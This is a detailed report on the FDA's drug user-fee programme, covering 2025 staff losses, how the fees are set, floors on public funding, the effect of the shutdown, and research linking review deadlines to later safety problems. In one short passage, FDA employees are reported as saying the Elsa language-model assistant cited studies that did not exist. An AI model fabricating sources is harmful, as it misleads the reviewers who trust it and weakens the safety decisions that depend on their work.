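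Critics worried more about the loss of experienced staff than about missed deadlines. Robert Califf, the FDA's commissioner until January 2025, wrote during the layoffs that the agency as he had known it was finished, because most of the leaders with institutional knowledge had gone. The performance report can't confirm or refute that, because its goals measure only whether reviews are on time, not whether they are careful.

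The timing of the departures also makes the report's good results less reassuring. Of the 1,219 people who left the drugs centre in fiscal 2025, 746 formally left in the last three months. Some had probably stopped working earlier, as laid-off federal employees can stay on the payroll for a time. But at the end of September the FDA was still reviewing 1,672 of the year's submissions, and a much smaller staff had to finish them.

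Some of the clearest effects of the staff losses were outside the reviews. The FDA postponed a workshop on drug manufacturing because speakers and policy staff had left or lost their jobs. It published Eastern Research Group's assessment of hiring and retention almost two months late, citing "unanticipated staff departures." Although such delays don't make any particular drug less safe, they suggest that the agency met its main deadlines partly by postponing other work, including guidance that helps companies prepare better applications.

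### AI tools for reviewers

The FDA hopes that AI will save reviewers time. In June 2025 it gave its staff Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model, which can summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write computer code. The agency said that the model did not train on companies' submissions, which contain trade secrets.

When Elsa launched, the public evidence for its benefits was weak. The FDA quoted a reviewer who said that an earlier pilot had cut some tasks from three days to minutes. In July 2025, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that did not exist. Both accounts could be true, because a tool can be quick at routine work and unreliable about the scientific literature, but neither includes an error rate.

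A useful test would give reviewers old applications with known problems, such as a side effect that a company had played down or a trial with missing patients. Half of the reviewers would use the tool, and the agency would compare how many problems each group found and how long they took. The test should include reviewers with heavy workloads, since a summary would help them most but they have the least time to check it. They are unlikely to notice if the tool errs in the same direction as the company's own summary.

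AI has also disrupted other plans. The FDA missed a 2025 goal to update its technology strategy and said it was moving its centres onto a shared platform, under an order from the commissioner that covered AI. It stopped publishing the strategy, saying that any such document "would quickly become obsolete". That may be true, but outsiders lost one of their few ways to follow what the agency was building.

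### Tying the fees to hiring

In February 2026, industry negotiators proposed changing the fee formula to reflect the FDA's "realistic ability to hire staff", Pink Sheet reported. They said this would give the agency more flexibility to add staff quickly. PDUFA VII adds a fixed sum to each year's fees for the promised posts, on top of the adjustment for expected workload, so companies pay for a post even if a hiring freeze keeps it empty. In fiscal 2025 the FDA collected about $98 million more in fees than it spent, though empty posts may account for only part of the difference.

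Companies can fairly complain that they agreed to pay for reviewers and got fewer of them in 2025. Linking the money to hiring would also encourage the agency to fix the delays within its control.

If fees fall whenever the FDA can't hire, a government hiring freeze also cuts the agency's future income. A temporary shortage of reviewers could then become permanent, because the agency would be short of money just when it was free to recruit again. One way to avoid this would be to hold the money for unfilled posts in a reserve that the agency could spend only on recruiting and keeping reviewers.

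The FDA published the proposed commitment letter for PDUFA VIII on 14 August 2026. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, called the deal the first in thirty years to be shorter, cheaper and "lighter on hiring". The current letter's staffing section is about "improving" hiring and retention, while the new one is about "transparency" in hiring and retention, according to *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, a summary by the law firm Akin. The new letter would also let the FDA extend a goal date once at its discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). An extension could help an overstretched team, but it would not add reviewers.

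### Signs that a review staff is too thin

A funder or auditor can check for most of these signs without reading a dossier:

- More people leave than join for several quarters in a row.
- The body reports how many people it has hired but not how many have left, or counts internal moves as hires.
- The total number of staff is steady, but a growing share of them are still in training.
- One discipline has so few specialists that a single resignation would hold up several reviews.
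- Major decisions are on time while meetings, guidance and inspections fall behind.
- The average hours spent on an application fall, although neither the applications nor the methods have become simpler.
- Finished reviews repeat the company's tables and contain few analyses by the reviewers themselves. An auditor would need access to a sample of internal reviews to see this.
- Companies get different answers to the same question when a reviewer or director leaves.
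- Managers can't say how long it takes to fill a post or why their last few candidates withdrew.

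## Setting the fees and protecting the public share of the budget

Each year the FDA works out how much to raise from the whole industry, divides the sum among the companies it expects to pay, and pools the money to run the drug review programme. It doesn't charge a company for the hours its application takes. Congress wrote the steps for setting the fees into law, and the agency publishes its calculations every summer.

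### From a revenue target to a fee

Companies pay two kinds of user fee. A company pays the application fee when it submits a marketing application, and pays half the full amount if approval does not require clinical data on safety or effectiveness. It pays the programme fee every year for each approved prescription product. Each strength of a drug counts as a separate product, but a company pays for at most five products per approved application.

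The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) sets out the steps to that year's target.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base revenue | $1,434,377,467 |
| Inflation, at 5.0313% | + $72,167,833 |
| Hiring and retention | + $4,000,000 |
| Capacity planning adjustment, for workload | + $0 |
| New posts promised under PDUFA VII | + $4,864,860 |
| Operating reserve adjustment | + $0 |
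| Other direct costs of PDUFA VII | + $40,627,674 |
| Target revenue, to the nearest thousand | $1,556,038,000 |

The base is the previous year's total, excluding the reserve adjustment and direct costs. Increases for inflation, workload or new posts therefore carry over into later years.

The inflation rate combines two figures. Pay and benefits per FDA employee rose by an average of 5.4494% a year in fiscal 2022 to 2024 and made up 62.9725% of the programme's costs. The agency applies the average rise in consumer prices in the Washington area, 4.3202%, to the rest:

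(5.4494% × 0.629725) + (4.3202% × 0.370275) = 5.0313%

The workload adjustment was zero, although the FDA expected about 8% more active drug development programmes in human trials than in fiscal 2024. Managers overrode the workload formula because they judged that the expected fees would already cover any staff the agency could add. Citeline's *US FDA User Fee Staffing* reported that the FDA had overruled the formula every time except once. In June 2026, FDA officials said that they expected no workload adjustment until the agency had restaffed its review functions, according to slides from the FDA's *Public Meeting on Financial Transparency and Efficiency* (2026).

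The operating reserve is fee money that the FDA has collected but not yet spent. The FDA must raise the fees if the reserve would cover less than 10 weeks of operations, and lower them if it would cover more than 14. The estimate for the end of fiscal 2025 was 10.28 weeks, so the fees for 2026 needed no change.

By law, application fees must bring in 20% of the target and programme fees 80%. The last step is to divide each part by the expected number of payers:

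application fee = $311,207,600 ÷ 66.469 = $4,682,003

programme fee = $1,244,830,400 ÷ 2,815 = $442,213

The 66.469 is the average number of full application fees that companies paid each year from fiscal 2015 to 2024, with a half fee counting as half. The annual number ranged from 45 to 82, so the choice of period greatly affects the result. Averaging only the last three years would have given about 49 full fees a year and set the fee at $6.3 million. The FDA also overstated the numbers for fiscal 2023 and 2024 by forgetting to subtract refunds and waivers, which made the fee too low. Citeline's *US FDA Corrects Errors, Limits PDUFA Application Fee Increase* covered the correction.

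The 80/20 split between programme and application fees limits the damage from a bad forecast. In fiscal 2024, application fees brought in 25% less than the FDA had estimated, but programme fees brought in 6% more, and the total was only 0.12% short. Under the first PDUFA, application fees supplied a third of the revenue, according to BIO (2026), so a bad year for applications would have reduced revenue more.

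### Why the fees fell in fiscal 2027

For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, a full application costs $4,600,753 and the programme fee is $416,857. These fees are 1.7% and 5.7% lower than the year before, although the base revenue rose by almost 6%, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026) suggests the staff losses of 2025 and a recovery in the number of fee-paying applications as possible reasons for the decrease.

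The recovery can't explain the lower application fee. The FDA still uses a ten-year average of the number of payers, and that average fell to about 65 when fiscal 2025, with 68 payers, replaced fiscal 2015, with 82. On its own, that drop would have raised the fee.

The staff losses are a better explanation, because unspent salaries build up in the reserve. In June 2026 the FDA projected that it would have $522 million in available reserves by the end of September, while 14 weeks of operations would cost roughly $430 million. The law required it to subtract the difference from the next year's fees. Multiplying the published application fee by 65 payers and then by five gives an implied target of about $1.5 billion. That is about $136 million below the agency's June plan, so the reduction was probably larger than the June figures suggested.

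Companies therefore already get back some of the money for empty posts, though late and only above the cap. The reduction doesn't lower the base, so the fees can recover once the agency hires again. (The cap would fall to 12 weeks by fiscal 2030 under the plan for PDUFA VIII, according to minutes from the FDA.)

### What the fee buys

A company owes the application fee whether the FDA approves the drug or rejects it. Steven Grossman, a policy consultant quoted in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*, says the fee buys timely reviews and more reviewers but "does not buy yes". Under the rules on the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page, a company can get 75% of the fee back if the agency refuses to file the application or the company withdraws it before filing. After filing, the FDA may refund some or all of the fee if the company withdraws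 and the agency has done no substantial work. A company that resubmits a rejected application doesn't pay again.

The revenue target largely removes the financial reason to approve products that the programme fee would otherwise create. This fee looks more troubling because the FDA collects it only on approved products, and each approval can add up to five fees a year. When the number of products grows, the FDA divides the same target among more of them, so each fee falls and the agency's planned income stays the same. The FDA can gain briefly if there are more products than it forecast, but the extra money goes into the reserve, which has a cap.

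Many applicants pay nothing. In fiscal 2025 companies paid the equivalent of 68 full application fees, while exemptions and waivers eliminated another 51. Most of the 51 were for rare-disease drugs, and ten were for small businesses submitting their first application. Reviewers do the same work on these applications, and the companies that pay fees cover the cost.

This means that no single approval or rejection changes the FDA's budget much, but the agency still depends on the industry as a whole.

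### The conditions on public money

The drug manufacturers accepted fees in 1992 on condition that the money would add to appropriations. The law now sets three conditions that the FDA must meet every year, described in the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*:

1. Congress must give the whole agency at least as much for salaries and expenses as it did in fiscal 1997, adjusted for inflation. If it doesn't, the FDA must refund the fees.
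2. An appropriations act must specify the amount of fees that the FDA may collect.
3. The FDA must spend at least as much public money on drug review as it did in fiscal 1997, adjusted for inflation. If it doesn't, it can't spend the fees.

The first and third conditions set a minimum level of public funding. Congress can't replace taxes with fees below that level without losing the fees too, so companies that want their applications reviewed have a reason to defend the FDA's appropriations.

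These minimums are low, though. In fiscal 2025 Congress appropriated a total of $3.52 billion for the FDA's salaries and expenses, against a minimum of $1.59 billion, so it could have cut the appropriation by more than half and still met that condition. The FDA spent $399 million of public money on drug review, against a minimum of $288 million, so it could have cut that spending by 28% and still met the other.

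The floor also rises only with consumer prices, not with the number of applications, the length of the dossiers or the size of the staff, so all the growth since 1997 can come from fees. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, writes in *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) that fees "by statute cannot replace" appropriations. That is correct about the 1997 amount, but if public spending on drug review had been at the legal minimum in fiscal 2025 and the programme had cost the same, companies would have paid 84% of the bill.

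The second condition gives Congress control of the total each year. Before fiscal 2010 the FDA sometimes collected more than the act allowed, and it still holds $79 million from those years that it may never be able to spend. Congress has since changed the wording so that the agency can use any excess.

### How the industry's share grew

Taxpayers paid for most drug review in the early years of user fees. Under the first PDUFA, from fiscal 1993 to 1997, the FDA spent an average of $58 million a year in fees on drug review. In 1997 it spent $148 million of public money on the same work. Fees covered about half the cost by 2004 and 77% in fiscal 2025.

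| Fiscal year | Fees spent | Public money spent | Share from fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1,109 million | $390 million | 74% |
| 2022 | $1,130 million | $351 million | 76% |
| 2023 | $1,251 million | $435 million | 74% |
| 2024 | $1,377 million | $395 million | 78% |
| 2025 | $1,360 million | $399 million | 77% |

Over these years, fee spending grew by 23% and public spending by 2%. Consumer prices in the Washington area rose by about 13% between 2021 and 2024 alone. Public support for drug review therefore shrank in real terms, even though the FDA met the legal conditions.

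The share for the whole agency is lower. User fees of all kinds made up $3.3 billion of the FDA's $6.9 billion budget for 2025, or 48%, according to BioSpace's *FDA Struggles To Keep Lights On Amid Shutdown*. The FDA also regulates food, and taxes pay for most of that work. Figures of "about half" and "about three-quarters" can both be right, depending on which budget they describe.

Drug regulators elsewhere also depend heavily on fees. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration recovers nearly all its costs from the companies it regulates. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its income from fees and passes part of it to the national regulators whose experts assess the applications. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency also relies mainly on fees, with some government money. None of the three regulates food in the way the FDA does, so the fair comparison is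 with the FDA's drug programme, which is not an outlier. Australia's regulator has a much smaller public share to protect. A high fee share shows how much a regulator would lose if the industry's money stopped, but separate evidence is needed to show whether that changes its decisions.

### What the fees may pay for

The FDA can spend the fees only on what the law calls the "process for the review of human drug applications". In 1992 the phrase covered work on applications before approval. In 1997 Congress added the oversight of drugs still in trials to the definition. In 2002 it let the agency use fees to monitor the safety of newly approved drugs for up to three years, and in 2007 it removed the time limit.

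The FDA can now spend fees on meetings with companies, policy and guidance, inspections for pending applications, research on review methods and the collection of side-effect reports after approval. It can also use them to enforce the further studies and safety programmes it requires for some approved drugs. In fiscal 2025 it spent $10 million of fee money on Sentinel, its system for finding safety problems in approved medicines. About $4.5 million of that went to developing the system and training staff, and $2.4 million to analysing particular safety questions.

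This expansion addressed a weakness in the original design. An agency that can hire people to approve drugs but not to monitor them afterwards will get better at approval than at monitoring. But the expansion made safety monitoring depend on industry money, including monitoring that can lead to a warning or the withdrawal of a profitable drug.

Appropriations still have to pay for some enforcement. Fees can't pay for reviewing advertisements once a drug is on sale, for most enforcement after approval or for routine inspections unrelated to a pending application. They also can't pay for work on generic drugs, which have their own user-fee programme. The FDA uses time sheets to charge the fees only for hours spent on permitted work. A cut in appropriations will therefore tend to fall on the enforcement work that companies have the least reason to pay for.

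### When the money stops

On 1 October 2025 much of the federal government shut down because Congress had not agreed on a budget. *Shutdown* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported the FDA's announcement that it would not accept any submission that required a fee until funding resumed. Companies were able and willing to pay, but under the second condition the FDA had no authority to accept fees for the new fiscal year without an appropriations act. Most of its other fee income was delayed too, since programme fees are due on 1 October or just after the appropriations act, whichever is later.

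The reserve kept much of the agency running. The FDA expected to keep about 13,872 employees, or 86% of its staff, working through the shutdown, according to Hogan Lovells' *What an FY 2026 federal government shutdown will mean for FDA*. Roughly 10,740 of them were paid from sources such as unspent fees. The drug programme had begun the year with about 11.5 weeks of operating reserves, and the shutdown lasted six weeks, ending on 12 November.

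Reviews already under way could continue, so the harm fell mainly on companies about to apply. Analysts at the investment bank Leerink Partners named AbbVie, Amgen and Bristol Myers Squibb among the companies the closure could affect, according to BioSpace's *US Government Shuts Down, FDA Closed for New Applications*. Advice slowed as well. The head of Viking Therapeutics, which is developing an obesity drug, said during the shutdown that communication with the agency had stayed surprisingly open but that a planned meeting might be delayed.

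A different problem arises on 30 September 2027, when the FDA's authority to collect fees runs out. The fee programmes for generic drugs, biosimilars and medical devices expire the same day (Brossi, Werner and Klock, 2026, *FDA Releases Draft GDUFA, PDUFA Commitment Letters*). Congress only had to pass a budget to restart the fees in 2025, but in 2027 it will have to pass a new user-fee law.

As earlier expiry dates approached, the FDA prepared layoff notices for thousands of drug reviewers, according to BIO, a trade group that wants a quick renewal and so has reason to stress the danger. Even if the notices never go out, the agency could lose staff, because a statistician with an offer from a drug company may not wait to see whether Congress acts in time.

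The vacancies have made a late renewal easier for the FDA to withstand. Its June 2026 plan projected $688 million in available reserves at the end of fiscal 2027. Subtracting the roughly $136 million by which 2027 fees seem to have fallen short of the plan leaves about $550 million, enough for around 19 weeks at the planned rate of spending. The reserves would run out sooner if the agency rehired quickly, as everyone involved says they want.

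### Fees, taxes or both

The best argument for fees is that they raised money Congress had not provided. The Chamber of Commerce points out that the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug in 1992, while the median approval time is now 12 months for a standard application and 8 for a priority one, and calls this a direct result of PDUFA. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a few very slow reviews can raise an average more than a median, but the improvement is still large. Carpenter's study found no sign that the source of the money affected review speed, so tax funding might have achieved the same thing, but in the 1980s Congress was unwilling to provide it.

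Fees also rise by formula. The PDUFA base grows every year with the FDA's salary costs, while an appropriation has to compete with everything else in the budget. Fees are arguably fair as well, since the companies profit from a faster review.

Regulated companies cannot withhold appropriations or bargain over their terms. An agency can also spend appropriations on work that companies would rather not fund, and it can redirect them more easily than fees when risks change. Their weakness is that the public has many other uses for the money and rarely notices a slow decline in a technical agency until something goes wrong.

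A mixture of fees and public money seems the better choice, but whether it is safer than either source alone depends on the details. The FDA needs an appropriations act before it can collect any fees, so if Congress fails to pass one, both kinds of income stop at once. A new body could have permanent authority to collect its fees, so that a late budget would not shut it down. The legislature would then lose its yearly check on how much the body takes from industry, so the law would need to cap the total.

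The law could also set the floor as a share of the cost instead of an old amount adjusted for inflation. If it required taxes to cover a quarter of US drug review, the FDA would have needed to spend $440 million of public money on review in fiscal 2025, $41 million more than it did. But a legislature unwilling to pay its quarter could also force the fees down, and the agency could lose reviewers. A sensible rule might let the fees continue for a year or two after the public share falls short, while requiring the agency to report the shortfall publicly.

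Whatever its mix of fees and public money, a reviewing body needs a reserve that would outlast the longest funding interruption it can reasonably expect. The FDA's ten-week minimum would have covered the six-week government shutdown in 2025. But a reserve can pay only the reviewers already on staff, and the FDA's did not help companies waiting to submit applications.

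## Setting review deadlines and measuring their effect on drug safety

Drug companies accepted user fees because they wanted decisions sooner and by a predictable date. Since 2008 researchers have argued about whether the FDA's goal dates for these decisions lead it to approve some drugs before it has finished examining them. The argument has lasted partly because serious harm from approved drugs is rare and can take a decade to come to light.

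### How the clock works

The goal for a standard review is ten months, and for a priority review it is six. Until 1997 the standard goal was twelve months. For a new molecular entity or an original biological product, the review period starts after the 60-day filing check, so a company that applies in early February can expect a decision by early February of the next year, or by early October if the drug has priority. For a new version of an older drug, the period starts on the day the application arrives.

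The FDA promises to meet these goals for 90% of applications. If it rejects a drug and the company applies again, the FDA has two months to review minor corrections and six months to review anything larger.

The FDA can extend a review deadline by three months for a major amendment, such as a new trial or a large reanalysis, but only once in each round of review. It cannot extend the deadline because reviewers have fallen behind.

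Other regulators have similar limits. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, report that the European Medicines Agency has targets of 210 days for a regular review and 150 for a fast one, and that Japan's targets are 360 and 270 days. The European clock stops while a company answers the agency's questions, so a slow answer doesn't use up the reviewers' time.

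### Why the FDA minds missing a date

No law requires the FDA to meet its review goals, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes, and the yearly fee calculation does not depend on them. The consequences of missing them are political. The FDA reports its results to Congress every year, and every five years it has to agree a new programme with the companies that originally wanted the goals. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, describe the penalty as the possible loss of tens of millions of dollars for staff. That threat may be weaker than it sounds, since the FDA began to relax its adherence to the goals in the spring of 2008 and Congress still renewed the fees in 2012.

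Even a weak threat can matter, because a late decision is visible immediately, while a bad one may not be visible for years. The pressure disappears once the deadline passes, since a review counts as a miss whether it finishes a week late or three months late. If the deadlines affect behaviour, approvals should cluster just before them and drop off afterwards.

An on-time rejection also meets the goal, so it is not obvious why a hurried team would approve a doubtful drug. Cohen and colleagues suggest that agencies get credit for the number of drugs they approve. They also suggest that companies and patients protest against rejections, while nobody sees the harm a rejection prevented. They point out that the FDA approves about 60% of applications, so approval may become the default.

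The studies below follow only approved drugs, so they can't measure the full effect of deadlines on patients. If deadlines also cause hurried rejections of good drugs, the data don't include the harm to patients who go without them.

### The 2008 study and the FDA's reply

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn started the dispute with *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They compared new drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before the goal date with those it approved at any other time. The outcomes were withdrawal from the market for safety reasons and a new boxed warning, the FDA's most serious label warning.

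They reported their results as odds ratios, which divide the odds of an event in one group by the odds in another. The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. For drugs approved just before the deadline, the odds ratio was 5.5 for withdrawal and 4.4 for a boxed warning. Both estimates were very imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for withdrawal ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

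The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of its drugs centre, also objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the goal date, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. But the study put fewer than a third of the drugs in the near-deadline group, probably because the researchers measured every approval against the original date, while the FDA sets a new date after an extension or a resubmission.

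Carpenter admitted that he and his colleagues had missed four or five boxed warnings, but said that more were missing from the FDA's own records. He published his data and a revised analysis, which KFF Health News described in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Between 1993 and 2005, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline later had a boxed warning or a safety withdrawal, compared with 5% of the 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%, so the correction reduced the ratio between the two groups from nearly 5:1 to 3:1.

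These percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so the result is sensitive to how the researchers classified each drug. This is why the arguments about individual dates and warnings mattered so much. If three of the 13 had belonged in the other group, the rates would have been 12% and 6%, and by a simple test the difference would no longer be statistically significant.

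### The 2012 study

In the first part of their 2012 paper, Carpenter and colleagues used 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to test whether goal dates changed when the FDA approved drugs. They estimated the chance that the agency would approve a drug in a given month if it had not already done so. For priority drugs with a six-month goal, this chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell almost twelvefold by the eighth month. Before the goals existed, there was no such peak in the sixth month.

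For standard drugs, approvals peaked in the twelfth month when the review goal was twelve months, and approvals in the tenth month rose sharply after the goal became ten. This is the most convincing finding in the literature, because differences among the drugs are unlikely to explain a peak that moves with the goal.

In the second part they followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, again comparing approvals in the last two months before the goal date with the rest. This time they adjusted for the disease treated, the company's record of earlier approvals, the number of existing drugs for the disease, priority status and the year. Drugs approved in those two months had higher odds of a new boxed warning (odds ratio 3.27) and of a safety withdrawal (6.92), and safety alerts were also more common. Manufacturers discontinued some forms of these drugs more often too, but that difference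 could easily have been chance.

The result held when the researchers matched drugs with similar characteristics, and when they compared the near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage before deadlines existed. Their tables also show smaller peaks in approvals in the ninth month for priority drugs and the thirteenth for standard drugs under the ten-month goal, when deadlines extended by three months would fall. The researchers counted these as approvals at "other times", although reviewers were probably working to a deadline then too. If haste does cause harm, the study may have understated it.

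The researchers suspected that the damage happens at the end of a review, when the team settles the label and consults outside experts. They found that the FDA was less likely to take a drug to an advisory committee after the goals took effect. Among drugs that had goals, those approved close to the goal date also seemed less likely to go to a committee, but only one of two statistical models gave a significant result. FDA staff had told the health department's inspector general in 2003 that they rushed to finish labels. This makes the explanation plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly.

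### From an odds ratio to numbers of drugs

Odds ratios make changes in risk sound larger than they are. The 2012 paper describes the probability of a boxed warning as 3.27 times greater, which is true of the odds but not quite of the probability. Converting the ratio to a change in probability requires knowing how often the event happens in the comparison group. The revised 2008 figure of 5% for the other drugs is a reasonable starting point, though a little high because it includes withdrawals.

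odds for other drugs = 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.0526

odds near the deadline = 0.0526 × 3.27 = 0.172

probability near the deadline = 0.172 ÷ 1.172 = 0.147

Out of 100 drugs approved near the deadline, about 15 would later get a boxed warning, compared with 5 out of 100 other drugs. The table repeats the calculation for the ends of the 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors in the paper. The 1% figure for withdrawals is an assumption.

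| Later event | Other drugs, per 100 | Near-deadline drugs, per 100 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed warning | 5 | 15 | 6 to 31 |
| Safety withdrawal | 1 | 7 | 1.5 to 24 |

The ranges include both trivial and alarming effects. By the central estimate, the 88 near-deadline drugs of 1993 to 2005 would have included about nine extra drugs with a serious safety problem, or roughly two every three years.

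Each such drug can affect many people. Carpenter and colleagues calculated that a safety withdrawal was associated with about 29,700 additional reports of deaths in the FDA's database. But the reports reflect only suspicions that a drug caused a death, many harms never reach the database, and the researchers declined to attribute the deaths to deadlines. A boxed warning doesn't prove that the FDA made a mistake, because sometimes nobody could have known about the danger, and many drugs with such warnings are still worth taking.

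### Attempts to repeat the finding

In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also disputed the 2012 paper, saying that its data contained clear errors and its analysis left out obvious confounding variables. When they corrected the data and added such variables, the link between deadlines and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. They worked for the agency whose decisions were in question, but they also knew its records well.

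A larger FDA team then looked for features of a review that might predict later safety problems. It studied more than 200 small-molecule drugs submitted after November 1997 and launched before 2010. RAPS reported that 11 of these drugs left the market for safety reasons and 30 received boxed warnings after approval. Neither the size of the clinical trials nor how close the approval came to the goal date predicted these events. They were more likely for drugs that had a priority review or already carried a boxed warning at approval.

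Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* that these problems were not discernible before approval and might not be avoidable. The claim that they might not be avoidable goes further than the evidence, because the team tested only information that is easy to put into a spreadsheet. A careful reader might notice a strange cluster of liver results that no summary variable records, and a deadline would leave too little time for that kind of reading. With about 40 events, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

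In the same year Nicholas Downing and colleagues published a study in *JAMA* of all 222 novel drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals, new boxed warnings and FDA safety communications over a median of 11.7 years. Brennan (2017) reported in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that 32% of the products had at least one event. The 123 events included 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals.

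Products approved near the goal date had about 1.9 times as many safety events as the rest. But products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many as those that took longer, so a short review is not in itself a warning sign. The FDA may finish quickly when a drug is clearly good, and the riskier approvals may be those where reviewers still disagreed as the date approached.

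Downing's study is the best support for Carpenter's findings from outside his group, but it isn't a fully independent test because the two samples share many drugs.

Cohen and colleagues avoided part of the dispute by studying deadlines that no law or agreement sets. They found that regulators approve far more drugs in December than in any other month. December accounted for 15% of American approvals between 1980 and 2016, compared with the 8% or so expected if approvals were spread evenly, and for 21% in their sample from Europe and Asia. Approvals also rose at the ends of months in both samples and, only in the United States, in the week before Thanksgiving. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of side effects than drugs for the same diseases approved at other times.

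The researchers found that drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and the result held after they adjusted for how widely patients used each drug in the United States. Companies also did not seem to time their riskiest applications to fall due in December. However, the American estimate is only marginally significant under the strictest controls, and side-effect reports are a rough measure of harm.

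The researchers estimate that hurried approvals lead to 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. The lower figure is the product of 77 December approvals, 1,200 side-effect reports per drug, the 20% excess in reports and the 7.6% of reports that involve a death. This calculation assumes that the drug caused every reported death, so the figure is more useful as a guide to the possible scale than as a count. The researchers also acknowledge that hurried approvals might help patients overall if regulators are normally too cautious.

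The December pattern suggests that abolishing formal goal dates would not eliminate rushed reviews, because people also hurry to finish work before a holiday.

### Comparing drugs before and after user fees

A separate group of studies asks whether drugs became less safe overall once reviews got faster. They give a more mixed answer.

Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Industry Funding of the FDA*, estimated that the user-fee laws accounted for about two-thirds of the fall in approval times. They found no statistically significant difference in the rate of safety withdrawals between drugs approved before the fees and drugs approved after. But withdrawals are so rare that even a large change in the rate would be hard to detect.

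Cassie Frank and colleagues (2014), in *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals*, counted boxed warnings as well as market withdrawals among 748 new drugs approved between 1975 and 2009. After up to 16 years on the market, about 27 of every 100 drugs approved after the 1992 law had received a new boxed warning or left the market, compared with 21 of every 100 approved before it. They said they couldn't establish the cause of the difference.

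In *The Risk We Bear* (2008), Mary Olson compared drugs by review speed instead of by period. Drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious reactions, including hospitalisations and deaths, after she adjusted for differences between the drugs and their patients. This conflicts with Downing's finding on reviews of under 200 days, but the two studies used different periods and measures. Reports of side effects rise with use, and boxed warnings depend on how the FDA responds to side effects.

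Tomas Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, tried to weigh the gains from having drugs on the market sooner against the harm from unsafe drugs. They estimated that patients and companies gained a total of $14 billion to $31 billion, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the extreme upper limit of the harm at 56,000 years of life lost, based on drugs submitted in the first two user-fee periods and later withdrawn for safety reasons.

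On these figures, the benefits of faster approval clearly exceeded the harms. The gain in years of life is a sum of money divided by $100,000 per year, not a count of people saved by earlier access. The harm estimate covers only withdrawn drugs, so it omits patients injured by drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning. Including those injuries would narrow the gap, but their total harm would have to be large to close it.

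The calculation also covers the whole user-fee programme, including the extra reviewers, so it can't show whether hard goal dates were necessary to get the benefit. Carpenter's 2003 study linked faster reviews to larger staffs, so an agency might get most of the gain with more reviewers and a softer deadline.

### What else could explain the pattern

Drugs approved near the deadline may have more safety problems later because they were harder cases, even if nobody rushed. An easy drug may get through in seven months, while a drug with a worrying side effect may take the team until the deadline. Adjusting for disease and priority only partly corrects for this, because a statistician can't see how worried a reviewer was. But the hardest cases often get an extension or an initial rejection, and Carpenter's method put many of those in the comparison group, so the bias could run in either direction.

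**Better monitoring.** A new warning can mean that a drug was more dangerous than the FDA thought, or that better monitoring caught a risk that would previously have been missed. The Canadian study *How safe are new drugs?* found that reports of adverse reactions in Canada rose by 799% between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions rose by only 107%. The share of new drugs that eventually left the market did not change. Review and monitoring may both have stayed the same, or monitoring may have improved while review became laxer, with the two effects cancelling out. Determining which explanation was right would have required the regulator's internal documents.

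Congress gave the FDA stronger monitoring powers in 2007. An analysis of 560 drugs found no significant overall change in the time to the first safety action, though some actions came earlier, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. So the law probably doesn't explain much of the increase. Changes in monitoring are a serious objection to comparisons between periods, such as Frank's. They matter less for Carpenter's and Downing's comparisons, since drugs approved in the same year faced much the same monitoring whether or not they were approved near the deadline.

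Review deadlines were one of several changes at the FDA in the 1990s. The agency also hired hundreds of reviewers, introduced faster routes for serious diseases and started to approve drugs sooner than other countries did. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce says that before the 1992 law, 70% of new medicines reached other countries first, and that about 70% now reach the United States first. The Chamber counts this as a success. But the FDA used to see how foreign patients fared before it decided, and now American patients are often the first to experience a rare side effect. Reports of side effects and safety warnings would rise for that reason alone, even if the deadlines had no effect on safety.

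### What each side can claim

Goal dates clearly change when the FDA approves drugs, and there is fair evidence that drugs approved close to the date have more safety problems later. The evidence does not show that deadlines caused most of those problems, or that the 1992 law did more harm than good. Bunching also reveals little about today's drugs, because approval near the date is now normal. The median approval times that the Chamber cites, 12 months for standard drugs and 8 months for priority drugs, equal the filing period plus the review goal.

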